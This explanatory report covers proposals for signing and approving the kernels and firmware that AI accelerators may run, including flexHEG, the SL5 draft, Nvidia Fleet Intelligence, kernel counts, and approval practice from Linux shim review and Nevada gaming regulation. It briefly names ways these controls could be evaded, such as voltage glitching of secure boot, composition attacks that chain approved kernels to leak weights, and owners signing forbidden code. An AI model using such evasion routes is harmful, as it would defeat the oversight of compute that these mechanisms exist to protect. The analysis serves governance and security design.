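# Approving the kernels and firmware that may run on AI accelerators: review, signing, speed and secrecy

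## What an accelerator would check before running code, and why someone must approve it

AI accelerators are the chips that do the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best known. Today most accelerators will run almost any program their owner sends them. Some proposals for securing AI chips, and some for governing their use, would add an admission check, in which the chip tests, before loading any code, whether someone has approved it. The check is a small piece of cryptography. Most of the work falls to whoever reviews the programs and holds the keys for signing approvals that the chip can verify.

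### How work reaches an accelerator

An accelerator sits in a server next to an ordinary processor, the host, which starts it up and then sends it work. At start-up the accelerator loads firmware, low-level code that runs on its control processors and manages the hardware. In *Part II* of a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) cite a figure of 10 to 40 small processors on each Nvidia GPU. Some of these make up a system processor with access to everything in the chip, including the memory controllers. Other components on the board come from several manufacturers and typically have their own firmware.

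Once the firmware is running, the host sends kernels, which are programs that run on the accelerator, such as a matrix multiplication routine. These are different from operating-system kernels. Developers mostly define a model in a framework such as PyTorch rather than write kernels one at a time. The framework turns the definition into a graph of operations. Each GPU's share of that graph becomes a series of kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Nvidia's proprietary drivers convert these into machine instructions. The host then repeatedly instructs the accelerator to run a particular kernel on a particular block of data.

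The hardware loads a binary, the compiled form of a kernel or firmware image, which a device can recognise using a hash and a digital signature. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, 32 bytes long for SHA-256, that changes if any bit of the file changes. A digital signature is proof that the holder of a secret key endorsed a particular file. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge it. An admission check would compute the hash of an incoming binary, verify a signature over that hash (or over a list containing it), and confirm that the signing key derives its authority from the root key, the one key the check accepts without further proof. If any step fails, the binary does not load.

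An accelerator can check who endorsed a file and whether it has been altered since, but these checks don't show whether the file deserved endorsement. A kernel that leaks model weights can still have a valid signature, so someone has to judge the code before it reaches the chip.

Many devices already check firmware this way through secure boot, which runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. Many also have rollback protection, which compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory and blocks older versions, so that an attacker cannot reinstall a release with a known vulnerability. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common physical attack on secure boot, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, so that the check wrongly passes. Designers can defend against this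 by repeating the important steps, but the attack shows how much the security of secure boot depends on who has physical access to the chip.

### The flexHEG proposal

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo, sketches an accelerator whose instructions would have to pass through a separate compliance processor before loading. A multilateral decision process would set the rules on that processor, which would reach the chip as certified firmware. Any technically viable way for anyone to bypass the check, including sophisticated physical tampering, should leave the device permanently inoperable.

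Petrie and Aarne worked the idea out in more detail, with two main components. The guarantee processor is a small, auditable, preferably open-source processor that checks what the accelerator does against a set of rules. It can then sign a certificate that the rules were followed, without sending the owner's data anywhere. The secure enclosure is a physical casing that protects against tampering. If the aim is only to verify past use, the casing needs to show evidence of a break-in. To guarantee that future use will follow the rules, it has to disable the accelerator permanently before an attacker gets through, for instance by discharging capacitors into the chip.

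In their preferred design the guarantee processor also controls an interlock, a component through which all data and instructions must pass to enter the accelerator. The designers of the check therefore need not understand or trust the rest of the accelerator. This would reduce performance. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on NVLink, the link between GPUs, would take about 3% of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, and encrypting all traffic to its main memory about 11%.

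For quick deployment, Petrie and Aarne would build the interlock into the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because data-centre operators can already swap that part. This makes the design weaker for controlling which kernels may run, because kernels come from the host and the network card mainly carries traffic between servers. The interlock would have to rely on the host's own declarations about kernels or read the accelerator's memory, and Petrie and Aarne concede that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify such reads.

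The most explicit approval rules proposed are for the guarantee processor's own firmware. The processor would accept an update only if enough members of a named group had signed it, and the accelerator could stop working unless it periodically received a licence stating a minimum firmware version. The accelerator's ordinary firmware would stay with its manufacturers, who already sign it and would have to help with any modification.

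Kernels get different treatment: Petrie and Aarne propose to watch them. They analyse four ways to check a claim about a workload.

- The developer keeps logs, perhaps including the kernels that ran, for a human auditor.
- Software next to the accelerator scans kernels and usage data and classifies the workload. A locally run language model could do part of this.
- The developer declares each operation, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of the results to see whether the declaration is true.
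- The owner can reach the hardware only through a framework that offers a limited set of operations.

Petrie and Aarne recommend putting the ambitious research effort into the declarations. None of the four approaches involves anyone examining a compiled kernel and signing it. The closest are the restricted framework, which would block code from outside it, and a library of pre-defined operations that they suggest as part of the declaration scheme. But someone must then decide what goes into the framework or the library, and a laboratory that invents a faster routine needs a way to get it added. They note that developers would have to adapt their workflows and that existing tools such as PyTorch may carry vulnerabilities, but they do not settle who would review an addition, against what standard, or how long the laboratory would wait. The memo leaves the same questions open. Its compliance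 processor could apply a rule to load only what is on a list, but the memo has no procedure for drawing up the list.

Kernel approval alone could not enforce many of the rules that governance proposals aim at, such as a cap on the size of a training run, because those rules concern how thousands of accelerators combine their work. Petrie and Aarne note that each accelerator in isolation "may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications". The same approved routine serves a small model and an enormous one. Kernel approval would probably still be useful, because a count of operations or a declared graph is harder to fake if only known kernels can run.

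All of this is some way from working hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility and rates on-chip metering, the category that includes flexHEG, as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power draw. Ansari also says the published literature has not addressed the performance cost of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor. The encryption estimates above cover one part of that cost.

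### The SL5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) does call for signed kernels, though it was written for a different purpose. It sets out what a laboratory would need to withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state attackers. SL5 is short for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation. The text is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) from a non-profit task force, written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls.

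The draft puts a laboratory's most sensitive model weights into weight enclaves, which are networks with no outside connection. Control SI-7(15), on code authentication, covers "all code executing on AI accelerators within Weight Enclaves, including operator binaries", which are compiled kernels. The accelerator itself must verify that the code carries a valid signature before running it. Under two neighbouring controls, the accelerator must also verify its own boot process, and it must accept only manufacturer-signed firmware, even when an attacker has full control of the host. A further control requires all enclave code to be tested and signed before deployment and bans interactive coding in the enclaves. Research code outside the enclaves runs under looser rules.

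Thiergart and colleagues do not think signing kernels one by one is enough. An attacker who controls the host could run individually approved operations in a sequence that carries secrets out, which the draft calls a composition attack. Possible remedies are to have firmware enforce an approved order of tasks, or to fuse operations into larger kernels and verify that these cannot leak data singly or together. The draft lists the feasibility of both among its open questions. Current chips also fall short of the draft's more basic requirement that the accelerator control code verification. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, verification depends on a protected environment in the host's processor.

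### Protecting an owner and binding an owner

The SL5 draft and the flexHEG proposal use much of the same cryptography, but their checks are meant to stop different parties.

Thiergart and colleagues assume the adversary is an intruder with resources comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Some intruders may be insiders, so the draft requires two people to authorise sensitive commands. But the laboratory as an institution wants the check to work, so it can run the whole pipeline itself. It can appoint the reviewers, hold the signing keys for its own kernels, keep the source code in the building and relax a rule that turns out to be foolish. No outsider needs to see anything, though the manufacturer still has a role in firmware.

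Governance proposals are meant to constrain the accelerator's owner. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who will cheat if they can avoid detection, from overt ones, who openly break their commitments. A company would most likely be covert and rely on a few trusted employees. Petrie and Aarne compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part in modifications that made cars wrongly pass their tests. A state under a treaty might put hundreds of specialists on a secret effort, or abandon the treaty and put thousands on breaking the mechanism. But an owner who holds the only approving key doesn't need to break the mechanism, because it can sign a forbidden kernel that will then pass the check.

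Someone other than the owner must therefore hold at least part of the approving authority. The owner has the chips in its own building, which is why flexHEG needs an enclosure and a tamper response. Outside reviewers may need to see code that the laboratory regards as a trade secret, and the laboratory's research then depends partly on their schedule. The manufacturer's signature on firmware is useful to a laboratory defending itself, but it may be a reason for suspicion to a state that distrusts the manufacturer's government. Petrie and Aarne warn that states taking part in design or manufacture could introduce subtle vulnerabilities.

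A weaker arrangement would let the owner choose the code. Accelerators with suitable hardware can produce an attestation, a signed report of the code and configuration they loaded, which an outsider could judge afterwards. Petrie and Aarne likewise argue that voluntary installation of updates to the guarantee rules is enough if the system only has to give credible evidence of what happened, because that evidence includes which version of the rules was in force. It is not enough if the system has to enforce the rules. Under attestation, the outsider still has to decide which code is acceptable, but does so after the run, when penalties are the only remedy left.

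### What existed at the end of 2026

Vendor-signed firmware is common, and ways to report on it are spreading. CHIPS Alliance publishes Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, the small protected block that a chip's other security functions depend on. A chip that includes Caliptra must measure the code and configuration it boots, and Caliptra stores these measurements and reports them in signed attestations. In this role, Caliptra records what started, and the recipient of the report decides whether that was acceptable.

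Admission checks on the programs that accelerators run are rare. *Security and isolation*, a chapter of an unofficial guide, describes one for Apple's Neural Engine, the accelerator in Apple's chips. The operating system's driver checks a program's signature, and the identity of the software submitting it, before any work reaches the engine. The engine itself checks little more than whether the request is well formed, so the protection depends on the security of the host's operating system. Hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices in which banks and others keep cryptographic keys, are a closer model for the SL5 case. Entrust's *CodeSafe 5 Application Authentication* describes modules whose administrator chooses which developers' signed applications may run. On earlier models, anyone with access to the programming interface could load code. The owner runs this check, and it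 does not restrain the administrator. No organisation appears to have published an account of running an approval pipeline for data-centre accelerators at scale.

The control on AI chips that drew most attention in late 2026 tracks the chips and does not cover the code they run. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool verifies which chips a company has and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that new official cloud partners in Southeast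 Asia had to enrol, while participation was voluntary for everyone else.

Fleet Intelligence does bind the owner, through Nvidia's commercial leverage, but its software only monitors. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source agent that sends server data to a Nvidia cloud service. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, it can also attest that components are authentic and their configuration intact. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, adds that it compares driver versions and software stacks across servers and cannot disable a GPU or alter its behaviour. A neocloud could therefore run any kernel on its chips and still pass a Fleet Intelligence audit. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not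 announced when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

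## Counting the kernels and firmware images that need approval

Published figures for the amount of code that runs on AI accelerators range from about two thousand items to more than twelve million, mainly because they count different things. Some count the operations that a framework offers, others the times a model uses them, and others the compiled kernels or the source texts behind them. An approval system has to handle binaries, but human reviewers would mostly rather read source, so the work of approval depends on the number of binaries and the number of separate pieces of source behind them.

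### How one kernel becomes many binaries

Programmers often write a kernel as a template, with blanks for choices such as the number format and the size of the data block it handles at once. The compiler fills in the blanks and produces a separate kernel for each combination someone needs. One example is FlashAttention, an open-source library that computes attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. *CuLifter* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates Nvidia machine code back into a form that compilers can analyse. The tool's test set includes 63 FlashAttention kernels, which cover the forward and backward passes of training, a range of attention sizes and three number formats.

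Each chip generation also needs its own version of a kernel. Nvidia's compiler turns CUDA source into PTX, an assembly language that does not depend on a particular chip, and then into machine code for one generation. Instruction encoding, registers and memory layout change between generations. For example, a kernel reads its arguments from offset 0x160 on Nvidia's Turing chips, 0x210 on Hopper and 0x360 on Blackwell. The documentation for AMD's *TensileCreateLibrary*, a tool that builds matrix libraries, lists more than 30 targets. Several chips appear three times, with a memory feature called XNACK on, off or unspecified.

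The same source also compiles differently under different settings. NVIDIA's *nvFatbin*, a guide to one of its packaging tools, lists options to fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step, to treat very small numbers as zero and to include debugging information. Any of these can change the binary's bytes, and therefore its hash. A new version of the compiler can too, because it may choose different instructions.

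Libraries must also match the software around them. Hugging Face, which hosts models and code, lists in *Build variants* the builds a developer must supply to share a kernel package on its platform. Of the 26 builds, 12 are for CUDA, covering two PyTorch releases, three CUDA versions for each, and two types of host processor. The type of host should not affect code that runs on the GPU, so some of the 12 may contain identical kernels. The list changes as new PyTorch versions come out.

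These choices multiply, so a kernel with 20 template settings, built for three chip generations and four supported releases, would yield 240 binaries from one source file. Developers can also leave out variants they don't need. *ExecuTorch* (2026), which covers PyTorch's system for phones and other small devices, describes build options that keep only the operators and number formats a model uses. These can cut a kernel library from about 2.3 megabytes to kilobytes. The same method would shorten an approval list, but developers would have to submit a new request whenever someone needed a variant that hadn't been built.

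Nvidia's software hides much of the variety by packing several versions of a kernel into one file, called a fat binary. The driver then picks the version that fits the chip. In *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025) worked out how these files are organised. A framework's library holds a list of elements, each containing a cubin, which is Nvidia's format for compiled GPU code, and a header that names a chip architecture. A GPU can load only the elements that match its architecture.

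It therefore makes sense for an admission check to hash the cubin. A hash of the whole fat binary would change whenever the vendor added a chip or altered the compression, even if every existing kernel stayed the same. However, a fat binary may contain PTX instead of finished machine code. The driver then compiles the PTX on the user's machine, and the result can change with the driver's version. The vendor would have to sign either the PTX or the output of every driver version in use.

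AMD generates much of its matrix-multiplication code automatically. Its Tensile tool tries candidate kernels for given matrix sizes, records the best ones in logic files and builds the library from those files. *Customizing Kernels with hipBLASLt TensileLite GEMM Tuning* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a post on AMD's blog, explains how outside developers can add to the library. The developer logs the matrix sizes that a model uses. One script then compiles and times kernels with many combinations of settings, another merges the best ones into AMD's library, and the developer rebuilds it.

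On AMD's MI300X accelerator, new kernels for 33 matrix sizes ran on average 2.25 times as fast as the library's default choice and 1.19 times as fast as the best kernel the library already contained. AMD made these measurements itself, for sizes it picked from real workloads. A laboratory serving a model to millions of users would probably want even the smaller gain. Under an admission check, every kernel tried in the search for faster ones would need permission to run, including those that are not adopted.

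### Kernels that appear only at run time

Some kernels do not exist until a program runs. The best-known source is torch.compile, PyTorch's built-in compiler. In an example from PyTorch (2026), a few lines of model code multiply two arrays, add a third and apply the sigmoid function. Ordinarily the GPU would run three kernels, each reading its inputs from main memory and writing its result back. torch.compile instead generates one kernel for all three operations, which cuts the memory operations from eight to four. It writes this kernel in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU code, and gives it a name such as "triton_poi_fused_add_mul_sigmoid_0".

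The contents of the fused kernel depend on the user's model. A researcher who swaps the sigmoid for another function gets a new kernel, and so a new binary, without writing any GPU code. Nobody could compile and approve every combination in advance, since even 20 simple operations can form 3.2 million different chains of five.

Kernels compiled at run time can be reused, which limits how many need approval. *Numbat* (2026) describes a machine-learning framework that passes arbitrary chains of such operations to NVRTC, Nvidia's run-time compiler, and stores each result under a signature of the operations involved. A second model with the same chain can reuse the stored kernel. So the number of binaries grows with the variety of models people try, and much more slowly with the number of runs.

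Kernels can also reach a GPU without Nvidia's CUDA tools. The same framework's newer kernels compile to SPIR-V, an intermediate format, and reach the chip through Vulkan, an interface that the ordinary display driver provides. An admission check that covered only CUDA's loading functions would miss them. This is a reason to put the check in the hardware or firmware, which every route has to pass through.

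More general kernels would mean fewer binaries to approve, but the AMD tuning results above show that specialised kernels can run faster. In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 39,893 Triton kernels that run on AMD chips. Of these, 18,000 started as kernels that torch.compile generated for PyTorch code found on GitHub. The team converted these to accept any input size, which suggests that the originals were tied to particular sizes.

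### What the published counts measure

The smallest figures count operators, the functions that a framework offers to its users. *Flashlight* (2022) gives 2,166 for PyTorch, 1,423 for TensorFlow and 60 for the Flashlight framework. These numbers are four years old. They are also a poor guide to the number of binaries, because one operator may need dozens of kernels for different number formats and chips, while another may only relabel data and need none.

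Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the largest figure in *FastKernels*, a benchmark for AI systems that write GPU code. They ran 11 models on typical workloads and recorded 12.4 million operator calls. Merging calls with the same configuration and the same input shapes and types left 87,700 distinct cases. Half of the operators had seven cases or fewer, while operators whose input grows with the number of words being processed had thousands. Most kernels take the size of their input as an argument, so one binary can serve thousands of cases. Since all the cases came from 154 classes of operator, there are probably far fewer than 87,700 binaries, unless a compiler specialises each one by shape.

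Counts of compiled code are rarer. The best available come from the test set of Zhao and colleagues, who extracted kernels for one chip generation, Hopper, from several libraries. The set may not contain everything in each library. Nvidia's cuBLAS, for matrix arithmetic, and cuDNN, for neural-network operations, are closed source. CUTLASS is Nvidia's open collection of templates for matrix arithmetic.

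| Library | Kernels | Cubins | Machine instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuBLAS | 4,137 | 177 | 5.6 million |
| cuDNN (three parts combined) | 6,347 | 57 | 9.5 million |
| CUTLASS | 641 | 105 | 0.7 million |
| FlashAttention | 63 | 63 | 7.0 million |

A cubin file can hold one kernel or more than a hundred, so the size of an approval list depends heavily on whether reviewers approve files or individual kernels. cuBLAS and cuDNN together have 10,484 kernels in 234 files, so approving files would take 234 decisions for this chip generation, each covering about 45 kernels on average. Approving files is also practical because, as Zhang and Ali-Eldin point out, a kernel and any other kernels it launches are always in the same cubin. But one faulty kernel puts everything else in its file in doubt.

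The number of kernels is also a poor guide to how much work review takes. The 63 FlashAttention kernels contain more machine code than all 4,137 from cuBLAS, because they average about 110,000 instructions each, against about 1,400. A reviewer with access to the FlashAttention source could read one template and rely on the compiler for the rest, but anyone outside Nvidia has only the machine code for cuBLAS.

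There seem to be no comparable counts for PyTorch's own kernels or for rocBLAS, AMD's matrix library. The rocBLAS count would be easy to get, because AMD's library builder has an option that writes the number of kernels per chip architecture to a file. For PyTorch, Zhang and Ali-Eldin report a measure of size, finding that GPU code makes up 68% to 91% of each of the four largest libraries in an installation.

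Much of that code goes unused. Zhang and Ali-Eldin tested ten workloads across four frameworks and found that up to 75% of the GPU code was unnecessary for the job. Some of it was for other chips, and some was for operations that the model never used. A laboratory that runs a few fixed workloads could therefore approve only a fraction of the code its vendors ship. This would be harder for a research group that changes its models every day, because an unapproved kernel that it doesn't need today may hold up its work tomorrow.

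### Launches, new binaries and new logic

Kernel launches, new binaries and new source logic occur at very different rates, so a proposal that confuses them can seem either trivial or impossible to carry out.

Kernel launches are by far the most frequent event. *GraCE* (Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine-learning programs launch hundreds of short kernels per iteration. If a training job launched 500 kernels per iteration on each GPU and completed five iterations a second, each GPU would see 2,500 launches a second. A CUDA program asks the driver for a given kernel only once, however often it then runs it, so an admission check can happen when the kernel is loaded and need not be repeated at each launch.

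Launch rates do matter for stronger controls. If firmware enforced an approved order of tasks, as the SL5 draft suggests, it would have to keep up with every launch. Ghosh and colleagues find that kernel launch time on the host processor is already becoming a bottleneck, which leaves little room for extra work at launch.

New binaries arrive with each release of a library, framework or compiler, and whenever a run-time compiler handles a new combination of operations. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, went from version 0.18.0 to 0.26.0 in the 127 days up to 25 July 2026, or about one new version number every 16 days. Each release can include its own kernels or require newer versions of the libraries it depends on.

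Most of these updates made little difference to speed. When Oliaro and colleagues ran 13 models on both versions, the median model gained 3% in throughput on Nvidia's H200 chips and 7% on the newer B200. But one model became 2.8 times as fast on the B200 because the update let the software use a new number format properly. An approval queue would delay small speed gains in most cases and large ones in a few, usually on new hardware.

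New source logic is code whose behaviour nobody has yet examined, unlike an old kernel that someone has recompiled. The available measurements are crude. *Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) estimates that PyTorch added about 400,000 lines of code a year and TensorFlow about 500,000, and that most of the added code stayed in place. For PyTorch, that is about 1,600 lines per working day. This figure covers every language in the project, including the Python and C++ that run on the host, so the share that runs on an accelerator must be much smaller.

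For human-written code, new logic grows slowly enough that people could at least try to read it, while compilers turn it into many more binaries. AI-written kernels weaken that distinction because each one is both a new binary and new logic. In one part of their collection, Liu and colleagues used AI models to write kernels in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, for 5,910 tasks and kept 22,397 working versions, almost four per task. All versions for a task should compute the same function, but each does so in its own way, so a reviewer could not assume that a finding about one applied to another.

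The full HIP collection has 62,153 samples, many of them generated between August and December 2025. If all of them had been generated in those five months, the rate would have been about 400 a day, excluding failed attempts. Every kept kernel had compiled and matched a reference implementation on test inputs. Such tests are evidence that a kernel is correct, but they would not reveal whether it also copied data somewhere it should not.

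Failed attempts count too, because an AI system has to run a kernel to find out whether it works. Oliaro and colleagues tested five AI agents on 133 operators. The simplest, Dr. Kernel, drew eight samples per operator and revised each over three turns, which allows up to 24 candidates per operator and 3,192 in all. It used 53 hours of agent time, and it can work on many operators in parallel, so a campaign like this could finish within a day. The stronger agents took far longer, with a median of 7 hours per operator for Claude Code and 12 for KDA.

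Few of the results were ready for production. Kernels that ran 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the standard versions when tested alone made whole models at most 1.25 times as fast. Only 20% of the sets of winning kernels ran correctly when the team put them into real models unchanged. After removing the kernels that caused crashes or wrong outputs, the team was left with 940 of the 1,560 placements it tried.

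How much AI-written kernels add to the approval workload depends on where agents test them. If agents can experiment in a research partition, a part of the cluster where unapproved kernels run under other limits, only the kernels they keep need approval, and those seem to be a manageable fraction. If every trial has to pass the admission check, a single agent can produce thousands of requests a day. A laboratory running many agents would then probably exceed any plausible review capacity unless approval were fully automatic.

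### Firmware

There are far fewer firmware images than kernels to approve, because firmware isn't generated at run time and one image usually serves every copy of a component. The eight identical GPUs on a board, for example, can share one approval. The other images are for the switch chips that connect the GPUs, the chips that link the board to the host, the management controller, the network cards and the power supplies. The makers of these parts release updates on their own schedules.

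Counting images can understate the review work, because a vendor can bundle the code for several of a GPU's control processors into one file, and a reviewer would still have to understand all of the code. Some GPU firmware also ships inside the driver package, so a routine driver update may change firmware without a separate release.

A new kernel binary is often old logic recompiled, but a vendor normally issues a new firmware image because it has changed the firmware, for example to fix a security flaw or a power management fault. A reviewer can compare the new version with the old one but can rarely skip the review.

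### A worked example

Some concrete numbers make it easier to compare ways of approving code. Assume an approval body that serves one or more large laboratories. All four of its inputs are assumptions:

- 60,000 approved kernel binaries in force at any time
- 2,000 new kernel binaries per working day
- 250 working days a year, which makes 500,000 new kernel binaries a year
- 300 new firmware images a year

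The figure of 60,000 is based on counting each compiled kernel as a separate binary. Zhao and colleagues extracted 10,484 cuBLAS and cuDNN kernels for one chip generation. If other generations have similar numbers and each release changes every kernel, three generations and two releases of both libraries would have about 63,000. That leaves out PyTorch's own kernels and everything generated at run time, so 60,000 may be low for a complete software stack. An approval body that counted cubins would need only about 1,400 entries for the same code, so the example tends to overstate the work for vendor libraries.

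The assumed 2,000 new binaries a day is harder to check. If Nvidia issued four releases of cuBLAS and cuDNN a year for three chip generations, it would produce about 126,000 new binaries a year, or 500 per working day. The other 1,500 would have to come from frameworks, run-time compilers, and human or AI kernel writers. That seems reasonable for a laboratory that keeps its AI experiments in a research partition, but it is too low for one that sends every AI trial to the approval body, because a single run of Dr. Kernel could use more than a day and a half of the allowance.

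The work would also arrive less evenly than a daily average suggests. One release of both Nvidia libraries for three generations would add about 31,000 binaries at once, or nearly 16 working days' worth. Under the assumed figures of 60,000 approvals in force and 2,000 new submissions a day, the average approval would last only 30 working days if the body accepted everything and the total stayed level. That might suit a serving system with frequent updates, but a training run that lasts for months would need longer approvals. The list would then have to grow, or the body would have to reject many of the new submissions.

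The estimate of 300 firmware images a year is the least certain input, because no published count supports it. It assumes 25 types of component, three hardware generations and four updates a year for each combination. With one generation and two updates a year, the total would be 50. With 40 types of component, four generations and monthly updates, it would be 1,920. Even that is fewer than one day's kernel binaries in the example, though a firmware image may take far longer to review than a kernel.

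## Who reviews the code and who holds the signing keys

In the worked example, an approval body decides on 2,000 kernel binaries every working day and 300 firmware images a year. Each decision involves four roles. The submitter, usually a vendor, a framework developer or a laboratory, produces the code and asks for approval. The reviewer judges whether the code meets the rules. The signer holds a secret key and uses it to endorse the binary. The operator of the admission check decides which signers' keys the accelerators accept, and keeps the check running.

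Giving one body several roles speeds up approval because it avoids handovers, but it makes errors and cheating harder to catch. A submitter that reviews its own code will tend to miss its own mistakes and can approve a function it has deliberately hidden. If the reviewer also signs, an intruder who takes over its systems can approve anything, and no one else compares the signed binaries with the reviews. A signer that also operates the check can remove every other signer's key and then refuse to sign a competitor's code. An owner that operates the check on its own chips can add its own key and then run unreviewed code.

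A laboratory protecting its own model weights can still keep all four roles in-house if different employees hold them. Under a governance scheme, though, the laboratory would probably only submit code.

When one party reviews the code and another signs it, the signer has to know that the binary it signs is the one the reviewer examined. Two existing approval systems, for Linux bootloaders and for gambling machines, have had to deal with this problem.

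### Linux bootloaders: volunteers review and Microsoft signs

Most PCs leave the factory with Microsoft's public keys in their firmware. Under Secure Boot, a PC starts only software signed with an accepted key, so for a Linux distribution to run on any PC, Microsoft must sign the first program that loads. That program is usually shim, a small bootloader that each distribution builds with its own certificate inside. Shim uses the certificate to check the rest of the distribution's boot software.

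Microsoft became the signing authority for PCs partly because the industry consortium behind the PC firmware standard did not want the job, according to a developer who worked on early Linux support (*A modern look at secure boot*, a 2026 talk). Microsoft ended up with the master key, and everyone else had to ask it for signatures.

The reviewers are volunteers from several Linux distributions, according to *shim-review*, a 2026 presentation slide. A submitter copies a template from the group's public repository, also called shim-review, and answers more than 30 questions, including why the whole world needs to be able to boot this binary and why the submitter can't reuse a shim that Microsoft has already signed for someone else. The submitter also names two security contacts, explains how it protects its keys, and supplies the binary, its SHA-256 hash, the build logs and a recipe for rebuilding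 it.

The steps in shim-review's *reviewer guidelines* are mostly concrete:

- The reviewer sends each new contact an encrypted email of random words, which the contact posts publicly to prove control of the address and the key.
- The reviewer rebuilds the binary from the recipe and compares its hash with the submitted one. If they differ, the submitter has to fix the build and try again.
- The reviewer confirms that the source is the official shim release and reads any patches. Using the wrong source is an outright failure.
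- The reviewer checks that the embedded certificate belongs to the submitting organisation, and that the organisation keeps the private key somewhere safe, such as a hardware security module.

Reviewers also consider whether the vendor will still be around to handle security problems, since a one-person outfit may disappear without warning.

The rebuild connects the source to the binary. According to shim-review's *submitting* guide, "nobody will trust and sign a binary that is not reproducible". The hash changes if the recipe pulls in a newer compiler a week later, so the group advises submitters to freeze their tools.

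It is hard to specify what makes a reviewer independent. In October 2025, the submission for iPXE, a program for booting over a network, had a label asking for two reviews. A participant explained that the rules call for reviewers unrelated to the project, not its own developers. Stappers (2025), in *iPXE 16.1 shim (new submission)*, objected that anyone who reviews a project becomes related to it, and asked for unambiguous wording.

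Once reviewers accept a submission, the submitter sends it to Microsoft for signing, as the Ubuntu Wiki's *What is shim?* describes for Ubuntu. The group and Microsoft don't seem to publish average waiting times, but individual reports give some idea. *It's dead, Jim!* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that Microsoft signed some shims in less than a day during a rush in May and June 2026. *My UEFI file signing submission keeps in "Review" state* (Bi, 2025) describes a file, not necessarily a shim, that was still waiting at Microsoft 13 days after submission. Review can take much longer than signing. In early 2025 a user called maxamillion complained in *Please resolve the seemingly stalled secure boot shim issue* that CentOS Stream 10 could not be installed with Secure Boot on, and that nobody had explained the lack of progress on its shim.

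Much of the delay probably comes from the small number of qualified reviewers. McIntyre both reviews submissions and prepares Debian's shim. When a Debian colleague asked about a delayed update, McIntyre (2025) apologised in *Bug#1089432* and said that review work for the wider project had taken up his time. In the 2026 rush, by McIntyre's count, the team accepted 21 submissions in about five weeks, which he considered a sterling effort. The assumed flow of kernel binaries would bring 21 submissions about every five minutes of an eight-hour day.

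The shim system can keep up because it has to approve very little. One signature covers a distribution's certificate, and the distribution then signs its own later software under it. Shim is also open source, so volunteers can read all of it, whereas a laboratory's fastest kernels are trade secrets. Microsoft's control over PC owners is fairly weak, because owners who manage their own machines can often add their own keys to the firmware, which the group recommends for small deployments. An accelerator check meant to bind the chip's owner could not let the owner add keys.

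### Gambling machines: laboratories test and a regulator approves

A casino owns its slot machines and could profit from altering their software, so its regulator faces a problem closer to the one in AI governance. Nevada is a useful example because it has handed most of the testing to private companies.

The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2012) defines an independent testing laboratory as a private laboratory that the Commission registers to inspect and certify gaming devices. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes (2014), registration extends to each person who owns, runs or is significantly involved with the laboratory. The Commission can revoke a registration.

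Greenberg Traurig's *A Fast Track for New Gaming Devices in Nevada* (2017) describes how the state approves a device. The manufacturer sends the device to a registered laboratory, which tests it against state standards and certifies it. The manufacturer then applies to the Gaming Control Board, whose Technology Division reads the material and asks questions. A field trial in a casino may follow, and the Board and the Commission give the final approval. The Board's chair has some discretion over field trials, but Vixio's *Nevada Regulator Clarifies Need For Gaming Device Field Tests* notes that the laboratory's certification is always necessary.

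Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions*, a device with all-new software typically counts as new, while revised software or a new game theme on an approved platform counts as a modification. A body approving kernels could similarly distinguish new logic from a recompiled version of code it has already reviewed.

After approval, the regulator has to check that casinos run the approved program. GLI's *Gaming Authentication Terminal* (2023), a white paper from one of the large laboratories, explains that the laboratory computes a hash of the compiled software, which the industry calls a signature. An inspector computes the hash again on the casino floor and compares the two. Nevada also gives its licensees a program, described in the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Hash Verifier*, that hashes a file and looks up its approval status. Under Nevada Revised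 Statutes' *Approval of gaming device or inter-casino linked system required* (2020), the Board keeps a list of approved devices, and anyone who operates an unapproved one faces disciplinary action.

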